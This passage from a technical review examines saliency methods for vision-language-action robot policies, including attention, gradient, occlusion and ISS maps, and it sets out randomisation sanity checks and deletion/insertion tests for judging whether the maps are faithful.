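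Yuan, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *StairVLA*, say that the share of attention is not a strict causal attribution, and that stronger evidence requires masking tokens and measuring the change in the predicted action. Their own results show why such a test is needed. They divided the denoising process into 100 stages and recorded attention for 16 image-instruction pairs. Towards the end of denoising, attention to the image rose in the first layer of π0's action network but fell in the first layer of GR00T's. They interpret both changes as a shift towards visual information, because GR00T's text tokens already contain information from the image. They may be right, but attention share is weak evidence for this shift if either a rise or a fall can support it.

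They also ran a masking experiment on 256 examples. Removing the image increased the error of the predicted denoising step more at later stages, though the effect shrank just before the end. This result supports their reading for the π-style policy and doesn't depend on interpreting attention.

### Gradient maps

A gradient method measures how much a number computed by the policy would change if its input changed very slightly. An action chunk contains dozens of numbers, so the tester first has to reduce it to one. With discrete action tokens, the log-probability of the chosen bin will do. For continuous actions, Zhao and colleagues average the $K$ actions in the chunk and project the average onto its own direction:

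$$u=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k,\qquad s=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the direction is held constant when computing the gradient. A pixel's score is the magnitude of $\partial s/\partial I$ at that pixel, combined over the colour channels, where $I$ is the image.

The choice of $s$ limits what the map can show. Suppose the average action is 3 cm forward, and a slight change to one pixel would add a small movement to the left. That movement is at right angles to $u$, so $s$ stays the same and the pixel scores zero, even if it is the reason the gripper heads for the left cup. Averaging over the chunk can also cancel a change that pushes the early actions one way and the late actions the other. For a question about left and right, the tester should differentiate the sideways position instead.

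With STAR switched on, a larger share of the gradient fell on the target object in all five sets of tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a harder variant of LIBERO. The success rate of π0.5 rose on two of the sets and fell slightly on the other three. More gradient on the object evidently doesn't always mean better performance, though this doesn't show that the gradients were wrong.

A plain gradient is also local, meaning it measures only the effect of very small changes to the input. If slightly changing the cup's brightness doesn't affect the policy's output, the gradient on the cup may be close to zero, even though removing the cup would send the arm elsewhere.

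#### Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017) introduced *Grad-CAM* for image classifiers. It uses the contents of a chosen layer instead of raw pixels. For a transformer with $n$ image tokens, let $h_{ik}$ be the $k$-th number in token $i$ at that layer. Then

$$c_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial s}{\partial h_{ik}},\qquad G_i=\max\left(0,\ \sum_k c_k h_{ik}\right)$$

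The method first estimates how strongly each internal feature affects the output. It then gives high scores to patches where influential features are active.

This needs one forward and one backward pass. In a flow-matching policy, the backward pass has to go through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory.

The $\max$ in the formula makes sense for a classifier, where a positive score is evidence for the class "cat" and a negative one is evidence against it. But the sign of a robot's sideways coordinate is only a convention. If the engineers had defined right as positive instead of left, every sum would change sign, and the map would highlight the patches it had blanked out. A Grad-CAM map for a continuous action should therefore show both signs or use the absolute value.

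Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine gradients with attention. For self-attention, their method starts with $R=I$ and updates it at each layer:

$$\bar A^{(l)}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\left(0,\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{(l)}_h}\odot A^{(l)}_h\right),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A^{(l)}R$$

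Here $A^{(l)}_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, and $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. A token that receives a lot of attention still gets a low score if changing its weight would hardly affect $s$, which should remove many of the useless peaks in a raw attention map. The method again needs one forward and one backward pass. The result still describes only small changes, and it again depends on which direction counts as positive because of the $\max$.

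#### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with the local nature of the gradient by fading the image in from a baseline $x'$, such as a black picture. For pixel value $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial s\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the tester computes the gradient at perhaps 50 points between the baseline and the real image, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. A backward pass typically takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so running both at 50 points takes about as much as 150 predictions.

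The scores add up to $s(x)-s(x')$, the total change in the output. This property, called completeness, provides a check on the arithmetic. If the gripper target for the real image is 4 cm from the target for the baseline, but the scores add up to 3 cm, the calculation needs more points. A correct sum doesn't show that the scores are assigned to the right parts of the image, though, and a different baseline can give a different map.

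### The layer changes the map

Attention maps and Grad-CAM both require a choice of layer. In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to one layer at a time in OpenVLA, π0 and their own policy, QwenVLA-OFT, using 1,500 recorded robot trajectories. In the early layers, the high scores fell mainly on the robot arm and the object it was handling. In deeper layers, they spread out and moved towards less relevant parts of the scene. A developer who looked only at an early layer would probably say that the policy had found the object, but would worry about the background after looking at a late one.

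Luo and colleagues then set the image tokens for the arm, the object and the area between them to zero at one layer, and let the remaining layers run as usual. Doing this at an early layer greatly increased the error of the predicted action, but zeroing all of these tokens in the deepest layers made little difference. The researchers conclude that deeper layers underuse the relevant visual information.

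The experiment shows that image *tokens* matter less in the deeper layers. This doesn't mean that the action depends less on the image, because the action tokens may already have copied the relevant image information by then, and zeroing the image tokens doesn't remove that information from the action tokens. The measure could also miss some effects, because Luo and colleagues compared the action with the human demonstration instead of with the policy's original prediction. If a mask moves the prediction from 1 cm left of the demonstrated position to 1 cm right of it, the error stays the same although the action has moved by 2 cm.

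Zhao and colleagues avoid the copying problem by covering the object in the input image and looking at the action's own hidden state. In π0.5, the effect of covering the object grew through the early and middle layers and then fell in the late ones. This suggests that some of the fading is real, though they measured the effect relative to the length of the hidden state, which can change from layer to layer.

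The choice of layer can also affect how well a robot performs. Luo and colleagues built a policy that uses an attention map to decide which image patches to pass on from a second vision network. They trained versions with maps from different layers and tested each version 50 times on each of four simulated tasks. The success rate was 85% with the map from layer 4, 69% with layer 8, 82.5% with layer 12 and 87.5% with layer 16. Averaging the maps from layers 4 to 19 gave 88%. Some of the differences may come from the separate training runs, but the low figure for layer 8 suggests that a layer shouldn't be chosen just because its map looks tidy. A published map should come with its layer number, the reason for choosing that layer and the maps from neighbouring layers.

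### Covering parts of the image

The simplest perturbation method is occlusion. The tester covers one region, queries the policy again and records the action distance:

$$O_i=\lVert \pi(x^{(i)})-\pi(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the action predicted from the original images, and $x^{(i)}$ is the same input with region $i$ covered. Covering one region at a time tests whether each region is necessary, so two redundant camera views each score zero. The method requires one prediction per region, or 768 predictions for three cameras with 16-by-16 grids.

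Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many regions at once. They draw $N$ random masks $m^{(k)}$, in which each region has a probability $p$ of staying visible, and average a classifier's output $f$ over the masks that keep region $i$:

$$\mathrm{RISE}_i=\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N}m_i^{(k)}\,f\left(x\odot m^{(k)}\right)$$

A region scores high if the classifier's confidence tends to stay high when that region is visible. RISE doesn't need access to the network's internals, but the scores are noisy unless $N$ is large. Petsiuk and colleagues used thousands of masks per image.

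### The Interventional Significance Score

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of Zhang and colleagues adapts RISE to robot actions. It scores the regions that a mask hides in proportion to how much the mask changes the action. The procedure for one moment in an episode is as follows.

1. Query the policy with the intact camera images and store the predicted action.
2. Draw a random 7-by-7 grid of ones and zeros and enlarge it to the size of the image.
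3. Keep the original pixels where the mask is 1, and put a blurred copy of the image where it is 0.
4. Query the policy again and calculate the squared distance between the new action and the stored one.
5. Add this distance to the score of every region that the mask blurred.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 100 masks, then divide the totals by the number of times a region should be blurred on average.

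In symbols, with $\tilde x^{(k)}$ for the partly blurred images,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ISS}}_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(1-m_i^{(k)}\right)\left\lVert\pi(\tilde x^{(k)})-\pi(x)\right\rVert^2$$

On average, this equals the squared action distance over all masks that hide region $i$. The reason is that a mask hides the region with probability $1-p$, and the division by $1-p$ cancels that factor. Because the masks hide several regions at once, ISS can give credit to two redundant views, which occlusion can't do. (In their formal definition of the score, Zhang and colleagues replace hidden regions with average token embeddings, but their experiments use blur.)

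Computing one map with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single prediction. The time grows in proportion to the number of masks, from 2.59 seconds for 50 to about 10.4 for 200. The robot queries the policy every 0.4 seconds, so the method is too slow to run during a task. For recorded episodes, the method can save time by computing maps for only some frames and blending them to fill the gaps. A blended map isn't computed from the frame it covers, so it could miss a brief change, such as the fingers touching the cup.

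Zhang and colleagues compare the 100 predictions that ISS uses with the 768 that occlusion would need, but they use a finer grid for occlusion than for ISS. On a 7-by-7 grid, three cameras have 147 regions, so covering each region once would take only about one and a half times as long as ISS.

#### An ambiguous setting

The paper calls $p$ a "keep probability" in the algorithm and a masking ratio in the table of results. The experiments use $p=0.3$, so an average mask blurs 70% of the image under the first reading and 30% under the second. Dividing by the wrong constant would rescale the whole map without changing the order of the regions. But the map mostly measures what a region contributes when little else is visible if 70% of the image is blurred, and what it contributes to a largely intact image if 30% is blurred.

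The reading also affects how clearly important squares stand out from the rest of the map. Suppose a policy with one camera uses only the grid square containing the cup, and blurring that square moves the action by 4 cm. The cup's square scores $4^2=16$. Every other square also gets a positive score, because the masks that hide it often hide the cup too.

| | 70% blurred | 30% blurred |
|---|---|---|
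| Expected score of the cup's square | 16 | 16 |
| Expected score of every other square | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Cosine similarity of two such maps with the cup in different squares | 0.996 | 0.908 |

Subtracting the average distance over all masks would bring the irrelevant squares to zero in this example. Zhang and colleagues correctly point out that this isn't necessary for ranking the regions, but it does matter for any calculation that uses the sizes of the scores. For instance, cosine similarity is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if their highlights don't overlap. Without the subtraction, the high background pushes it close to 1 even when the maps highlight different places.

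The fixed denominator also adds avoidable noise. If 75 masks happen to cover one irrelevant square and 65 cover another, the first will tend to score about 15% higher. Dividing by the actual number of masks over each square would remove this difference. Zhang and colleagues reject this as biased, but it is unbiased if the masks are independent and at least one covers the square. In their algorithm, they also don't mention reusing the same starting noise for every query of π0.5.

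The heat maps use 100 masks and $p=0.3$ because this setting disturbed the action least among the 20 tried. Choosing the setting this way keeps the masked images within what the policy can handle, but masks that hid nothing would disturb the action even less. It would be more useful to compute the map twice with different random masks and check whether the same regions rank highest.

#### The robustness and fidelity experiments

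Zhang and colleagues say on their project page that ISS maps faithfully explain which regions the policy depends on. Two experiments on π0.5 compare ISS with an attention map and with token norm, which scores a patch by the length of its embedding.

For the robustness experiment, they selected the 200 episodes (5%) in which noise changed the action least. They then added noise to the irrelevant parts of the images and compared the maps before and after. The cosine similarity was 0.995 for ISS, 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token norm. As the table above shows, a value of 0.995 may mean little if the map has a high background. Stable maps also aren't necessarily faithful, since token norm, the most stable of the three, did worst in the second experiment.

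The fidelity experiment used 1,000 random episodes and changed the irrelevant regions in three ways: by adding texture, by warping them and by blurring random patches. It tested whether the map changed more in episodes where the action changed more. The correlations for texture, warping and blurring were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for ISS, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.40 for token norm.

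The main weakness of this design is that it doesn't test whether the maps highlight the right regions. Rearranging the squares of every ISS map in the same random order would make the maps highlight the wrong regions, but it wouldn't change the cosine similarity between any two maps or any of the three correlations.

The comparison also partly favours ISS, because both the score and the check use action distance. In some episodes, almost any change to the image may move the action a lot, so the added texture will change the action and the blurred masks will probably produce an erratic map. In steadier episodes, both effects will be small. This difference between episodes could create a correlation on its own. The patch test is even closer to the method, since it reuses ISS's own 7-by-7 blurred masks. That doesn't seem to have helped ISS, because its lead over attention is between 0.14 and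 0.16 in all three tests.

The attention map was a weak baseline as well. Zhang and colleagues took it from the last layer of the vision encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction. It measures how much attention each patch receives from other patches, so the same image would give the same map for "pick up the cup" and "close the drawer". Attention from the action tokens would have been a fairer comparison. The experiment provides some evidence that ISS maps reflect changes in the policy's behaviour better than this encoder map does, but it doesn't establish the claim on the project page.

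### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some saliency methods can be no better than guessing at answering certain questions. The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the given input and its output on a baseline, or its average output over several baselines. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of models equal the sums of its scores for the individual models. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorems also assume that the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

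Suppose a user sees only the scores and wants to know whether a small change to one input would change the output. Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers yes when the output would change, and specificity is the probability that they answer no when it wouldn't, each measured on the model in the class for which it is lowest. By the theorem, the two can't add up to more than 1. A weighted coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time already reaches that limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

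An example with one input shows why. Let the cup's contrast run from 0 (invisible) to 1 (as in the real image). Policy A moves its gripper target from 0 to 4 cm as the contrast rises from 0 to 0.5, and keeps it there. Policy B leaves the target at 0 until the contrast reaches 0.5, then moves it steadily to 4 cm as the contrast rises to 1. With an invisible cup as the baseline, integrated gradients give the cup a score of 4 cm for both policies. But if the cup fades slightly, to a contrast of 0.9, policy A's target doesn't move, while policy B's moves by 0.8 cm. The score correctly measures the effect of making the cup disappear, but doesn't show the effect of fading it slightly. With several inputs, linearity prevents the other scores from supplying this information.

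The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that integrated gradients are wrong for a particular trained VLA. Real policies may behave more regularly than the functions in the proof. The theorems also don't cover raw attention, Grad-CAM or ISS, because those methods' scores don't add up to a difference in output, but this is no evidence that those methods are any better for answering the question.

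A tester who can run the policy can still test it directly and isn't limited to the scores. One extra prediction at a contrast of 0.9 distinguishes policy A from policy B. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly, which can do better than more complicated saliency methods. Testing the claim that greying out a cup moves the gripper target by at least 2 cm takes two predictions per draw of the starting noise, plus one for the equally large patch of table. A claim about *every* small change to the cup is harder to test, since each prediction covers only one change.

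## Comparing maps from trained and randomised models

The randomisation test replaces a policy's weights, which hold everything it has learned, with random numbers. The policy can then no longer tell a cup from a table, so the heat map for its action should change. If the map looks the same, it can't have depended on what the policy learned. The test needs no human labels and, in its basic form, no extra training.

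The test guards against maps that look like explanations but don't depend on the policy. An edge detector, for example, can outline the cup, the gripper and the plate from sharp changes in brightness alone, and many people would accept its output as an explanation of a grasp.

### The original checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed the test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and ran it in several forms. Full randomisation gives every weight a new random value. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, with a new map at each step. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Independent randomisation gives new values to one layer at a time and leaves the others as trained, which shows which layers a map depends on.

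"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tests the effect of shuffling the training labels. It trains a network until it reproduces more than 95% of the shuffled labels, then compares its maps with those of a normally trained network. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. A method that gives both networks the same maps can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

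Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores in two maps, once with the scores' signs and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two maps for brightness, contrast and pattern. The fourth compares the directions of edges. To estimate the similarity expected by chance, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

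Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, clearly failed because its maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM maps, failed too. In one example, the network predicted a child's age from an X-ray, which is fairly close to a robot policy because the output is a number. Guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map with completely random weights as with trained ones.

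Adebayo and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but the result for Grad-CAM depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth.

The measures also gave conflicting results for integrated gradients. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks were randomised, and both SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, and that difference still contains the picture when random weights scramble the gradient.

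Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left out the input multiplier in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*. The Inception maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half as high as with the multiplier. On a text classifier, the maps changed right away with or without the multiplier, because adding up the scores within each word's embedding largely cancelled its effect. The same method could therefore fail the check on a VLA's images and pass it on the instruction. They recommend computing maps with and without the multiplier.

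### When a fixed map is not the method's fault

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images can make a good method fail this comparison. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a black background, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, so faithful maps of both would highlight it.

They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network and for a network trained on ImageNet but not on the new task.

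The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Its evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, and it doesn't help someone whose trained and random maps look identical on ordinary photographs. But it does suggest that a robot scene makes a much better test when it contains several objects and the instruction names only one. If the table holds a single cup, a map that stays the same after randomisation is hard to interpret.

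Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that randomisation checks conflict with tests that blur parts of the image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs layer by layer, did poorly on the randomisation checks. But they were considerably better than plain or integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the classifier's score when blurred.

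Part of the explanation is noise. One factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. A saliency method that produces pure noise would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which probably accounts for some of their success in these checks.

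The other part is that a partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34 classifier, its class scores stayed correlated with the original ones, and the map barely changed. ResNets have skip connections, another name for residual connections, so the network's output is roughly

$$f(x)\approx A(x;\theta_R)+B(x)$$

where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights $\theta_R$. A faithful map has to keep the contribution of $B$. Transformers have skip connections around every attention and feed-forward block, so randomising a single layer of a VLA may change very little.

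Highly active features also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomised. Suppose one group of features is ten times as active as another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, random weights give the less active group the larger of two positive contributions at most about 3% of the time. So if a brightly patterned cup strongly activates the vision encoder, it will probably also influence an action head with random weights.

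Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test, but advise using it only to decide whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. For a robot policy, the tester should also check that the *action* changed before counting an unchanged map as a failure.

### Object detectors and vision transformers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) extended the checks to networks that draw boxes around objects. Some of the maps explain a box coordinate, which is a continuous number like those in a robot action. The researchers tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without averaging over noisy copies of the image, on three detectors and 15 images.

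The outcome depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. For EfficientDet-D0, a random network gave a noisy map even with guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at ReLU units, and that detector has none, so the method reduces to a plain gradient. The same would happen in OpenVLA's language model, which has no ReLU units either. For Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image as more weights became random, but SSIM remained fairly high because the map was still a checkerboard.

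Padmanabhan and colleagues are inconsistent about which tests were passed. They report in the results section that every method passed the weight test, but they conclude that SSD's maps are insensitive to the weights and that only EfficientDet passes both the weight and the label tests. They ran the label test only on SSD, where every method passed. Their work usefully shows that a method's result on one network can't be assumed to hold for another.

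Researchers have since applied weight randomisation to vision transformers. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention modules of a small classifier from the top down, which destroyed its maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its classifier's maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

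A saliency map can pass this test and still be unfaithful, because it can depend on the policy's weights and still give the wrong regions high scores. Suppose a program uses the weights as the seed for a random number generator and paints the resulting noise over the image. New weights give completely different noise, so the map passes, although it contains no information about the cup or anything else. A map meant to show what the policy learned must still pass, provided that the randomised policy depends on different regions from the trained one.

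### A procedure for a VLA

For some maps, the policy's design already determines part of the result of this comparison. Attention weights depend only on earlier calculations. For example, the vision encoder's attention map, which Zhang and colleagues compared with ISS, would not change if the language backbone and action head were randomised.

| Randomised part | Attention in the vision encoder | Action-token attention in OpenVLA-OFT | Action-token attention in π0 | Gradient map or ISS |
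|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action head | Cannot change | Cannot change | Can change | Can change |
| Language backbone | Cannot change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Vision encoder | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |

OpenVLA-OFT computes this attention in the language backbone, before its small action head, while π0 computes it inside the action expert. If randomising part of the policy cannot change the map, the map cannot show how that part uses the image, and no experiment is needed to establish this.

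For the other combinations, a reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. Choose about 50 recorded frames from different episodes and stages of the task, with several objects in view. Keep the images, instruction and robot state the same throughout.
2. Compute each map with the trained policy, then compute it again with fresh random masks and starting noise. The similarity between the two versions shows how repeatable the map is.
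3. Randomise the action head, the language backbone and the vision encoder separately. Then randomise the head and backbone together, and finally all three. Repeat each with five sets of random weights.
4. Record how far each randomised policy's action moves from the original, and whether its actions still differ between frames.
5. Recompute the maps with the same masks and noise as the first version in step 2.
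6. Normalise the maps and compare each one with the original by rank correlation and SSIM.

The original OpenVLA has no separate action head, so its output layer is randomised instead. The cascade starts at the action output and works backwards. Comparing it with randomising each component separately shows whether a map changes only once the vision encoder is randomised.

The size of the random weights affects the comparison. If they are very small, each transformer block adds almost nothing to what the skip connection carries, and a random head may produce nearly the same action for every image, leaving almost no variation for the map to explain. Shuffling the numbers within each trained weight matrix keeps their sizes and avoids most of this problem.

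The comparison should use the same masks and starting noise for the trained and randomised policies. Otherwise the maps would differ even if the weights had no effect, and the saliency method would pass the test too easily. As with masking, one noise sample isn't enough, so the comparison should use several.

These comparisons take little computing time. Five randomised versions, five sets of weights and 50 frames make 1,250 maps, which take about 1.8 hours to compute for one noise sample at 5.18 seconds per ISS map.

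#### Normalising the maps

Rank correlation ignores the overall size of the scores, but SSIM doesn't, so each map should be divided by the sum of its absolute scores or a similar total. The original size of the scores is also worth reporting. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' label test, the largest scores from the two networks differed by a factor of more than a trillion, but both maps filled the whole colour scale after normalisation.

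SSIM should also be calculated on the patch grid, not the enlarged overlay. If a 16-by-16 map is enlarged to 224 pixels without smoothing, each patch becomes a uniform square 14 pixels wide, and about half of all 5-by-5-pixel windows lie entirely inside one square. In those windows, both variances and the covariance are zero, so the factor shown earlier equals 1 whatever the maps look like.

### Interpreting the similarity

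Suppose a map ranks five patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 1 is the most important. After the tester randomises the action head, the same patches have ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. With $d_i$ for the change in the rank of patch $i$, and $n$ patches, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times4}{5\times24}=0.8$$

Randomising the action head has erased everything it learned, but only two pairs of neighbours have swapped places in the map. If the action has changed a lot, the map may not reflect what the head learned.

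One such frame is weak evidence, since 8 of the 120 possible orders of five patches give a correlation of at least 0.8. For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five patches and 0.14 for the 49 squares of an ISS map. Here $n$ should be the number of squares, not pixels, because enlarging the map adds pixels but no information. An average of 0.8 over 50 varied frames would be very hard to attribute to chance.

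The trained and random policies could still have similar maps for reasons other than a fault in the saliency method. In a wrist camera, the gripper occupies the same place in nearly every frame and may affect both policies. Image edges can also affect both. Blurring a bare tabletop hardly alters any pixels, while blurring a patterned cup alters many, so even a random policy's output will usually change more when the cup is blurred. ISS maps of the two policies could then agree because both follow the texture of the image.

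The tester can remove the part of each map that stays the same across frames by averaging each policy's maps over many other frames from the same camera and subtracting that average from the map being tested. The result shows how the map differs from that policy's usual map. If the correlation between the trained and randomised policies' maps then drops from 0.8 to near zero, most of the similarity came from things like the fixed gripper. If the correlation stays high, the frame-specific parts of the maps are also similar, which is still a warning that the saliency method may not reflect what the policy learned.

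A partial correlation does a similar job. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) used one to check whether attention maps predicted where people look beyond the general tendency to look at the centre. For maps $A$ and $B$ and a shared average map $C$,

$$\rho_{AB\cdot C}=\frac{\rho_{AB}-\rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}}$$

If $A$ and $B$ correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.9 with the average, their partial correlation controlling for the average is −0.05, so the apparent agreement disappears. If each correlates at only 0.5 with the average, the partial correlation is 0.73.

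Neither correction removes the edges of objects that move between frames. For those edges, $C$ can be the output of an edge detector run on each frame. Subtraction may also remove a real dependence, because a policy can rely on the gripper in every frame. Researchers should therefore report both the original and the corrected correlations.

### Training on shuffled actions or instructions

The label test has an equivalent for robots, but it requires training a second policy. A team can keep this training manageable by fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations. The test measures different things depending on what the team shuffles.

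Shuffling action chunks between individual frames breaks nearly every link between what the robot observes and what it should do, while swapping whole action sequences between episodes leaves more of those links intact. If most reaches begin by moving forward and end by closing the gripper, the arm's position still predicts much of the movement after a swap. A policy trained on the swapped data may then rightly depend on the arm. If its saliency maps highlight the arm as the original policy's maps do, that similarity would not show that the saliency method is faulty.

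A more specific test is to train a policy on data in which the instructions have been shuffled between episodes. The images are still paired with the correct movements, but the instruction no longer indicates which object to reach for. This works best when the opening scenes look alike, as in LIBERO-Goal, because otherwise the policy can infer the task from the scene. If a saliency method highlights the named object as strongly for this policy as for one trained normally, the highlighting is poor evidence that the normal policy followed the instruction.

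*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) used a similar control for a vision transformer. It trained one copy to match maps of where people looked in each image, and another on the same maps assigned to the wrong images. Both copies got the same amount of training and the same kinds of maps, so any difference between them must come from the correct pairing. A robot comparison also needs both policies to have the same starting weights, number of updates and demonstrations. The shuffled policy should reach a low training error, as in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, to show that it has learned the shuffled pairs rather than just outputting an average action.

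### Existing evidence from VLAs

Three arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 found no study that randomises a trained VLA's weights and compares its heat maps before and after. The searches could have missed a test published elsewhere. The STAR experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close. It changed the policy's hidden states but none of its learned weights, and the attention maps stayed similar.

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares attention in two action heads after training. One started as a copy of the language model's last layers, and the other started with random weights. Over 64 rollouts of each policy, the first head put an average of 23.3% of its attention on the instruction, compared with 5.5% for the second, and the two ranges didn't overlap.

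The second head started from random weights, but this isn't a randomisation test, because Sun and colleagues measured attention after training it. By then it succeeded in 72.7% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, against 79.8% for the first head. Similar attention in the two heads would not have counted against attention maps, because both could have learned to use the same information. The difference they found doesn't count in the maps' favour either. It shows that attention depends on how training began, but not whether it reflects what the action depended on. In one example, the word that received the most attention was "assistant", which comes from the prompt's formatting, not the task. A randomisation test would replace the weights of either trained head with random ones and compute the maps without further training.

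In the study, the copied head's weight matrices had a similarity score of 0.76 with the original language model's after fine-tuning, compared with 0.24 for the randomly initialised head. Some of the copied head's attention pattern may therefore come from the language model rather than the robot demonstrations. A tester could check this by restoring the vision encoder and language backbone to their weights from before robot training. If the map stays the same while the action changes, it probably reflects what the model learned from web data and little of what the robot data added.

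*Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) gives a reason for this comparison. Its attention maps highlighted the relevant object and where to grasp it before any fine-tuning on the task, when the robot could not yet do the task reliably. The policy may have located the object and lacked only the skill to pick it up. But a map that looked right before fine-tuning can't be evidence that fine-tuning taught the policy where to look.

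## Deletion and insertion tests on recorded frames

A deletion test checks whether the regions a heat map highlights matter for the policy's action. It does this more directly than randomising the policy's weights, which can show only that the map depends on what the policy learned. The tester takes one recorded frame, removes its regions from the highest heat-map score to the lowest, and measures how far the predicted action moves after each removal. An insertion test starts with every region removed and restores them in the same order. The robot never carries out the new actions, so both tests concern one decision at a time.

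### From class probabilities to actions

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests for image classifiers, along with their RISE maps. Neither test needs human labels. For deletion, they set the highest-scoring pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed. If the classifier relied on those pixels, the probability drops quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels, so a larger area is better. With a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

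Later researchers replaced the class probability with other outputs. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) measures how similar a detected box stays to the original one. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a vision-language model still is to produce its original answer, supplying the answer's earlier words when scoring each new word. For a policy that outputs action tokens one after another, supplying the original tokens could hide part of a deletion's effect, because the later tokens may be predictable from the earlier ones. Letting the policy generate the whole action again is safer.

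For continuous actions, the natural replacement is the action distance. Let $x^{-k}$ be the frame without its $k$ highest-scoring regions, $x^{+k}$ the frame with only those regions, and $d(\cdot)$ the distance between the new action and the original one. With $n$ regions, the two curves are

$$D_k=\frac{d(x^{-k})}{d(x^{-n})},\qquad I_k=1-\frac{d(x^{+k})}{d(x^{-n})}$$

and the area under either curve $C$ is

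$$\mathrm{Area}(C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{C_{k-1}+C_k}{2}$$

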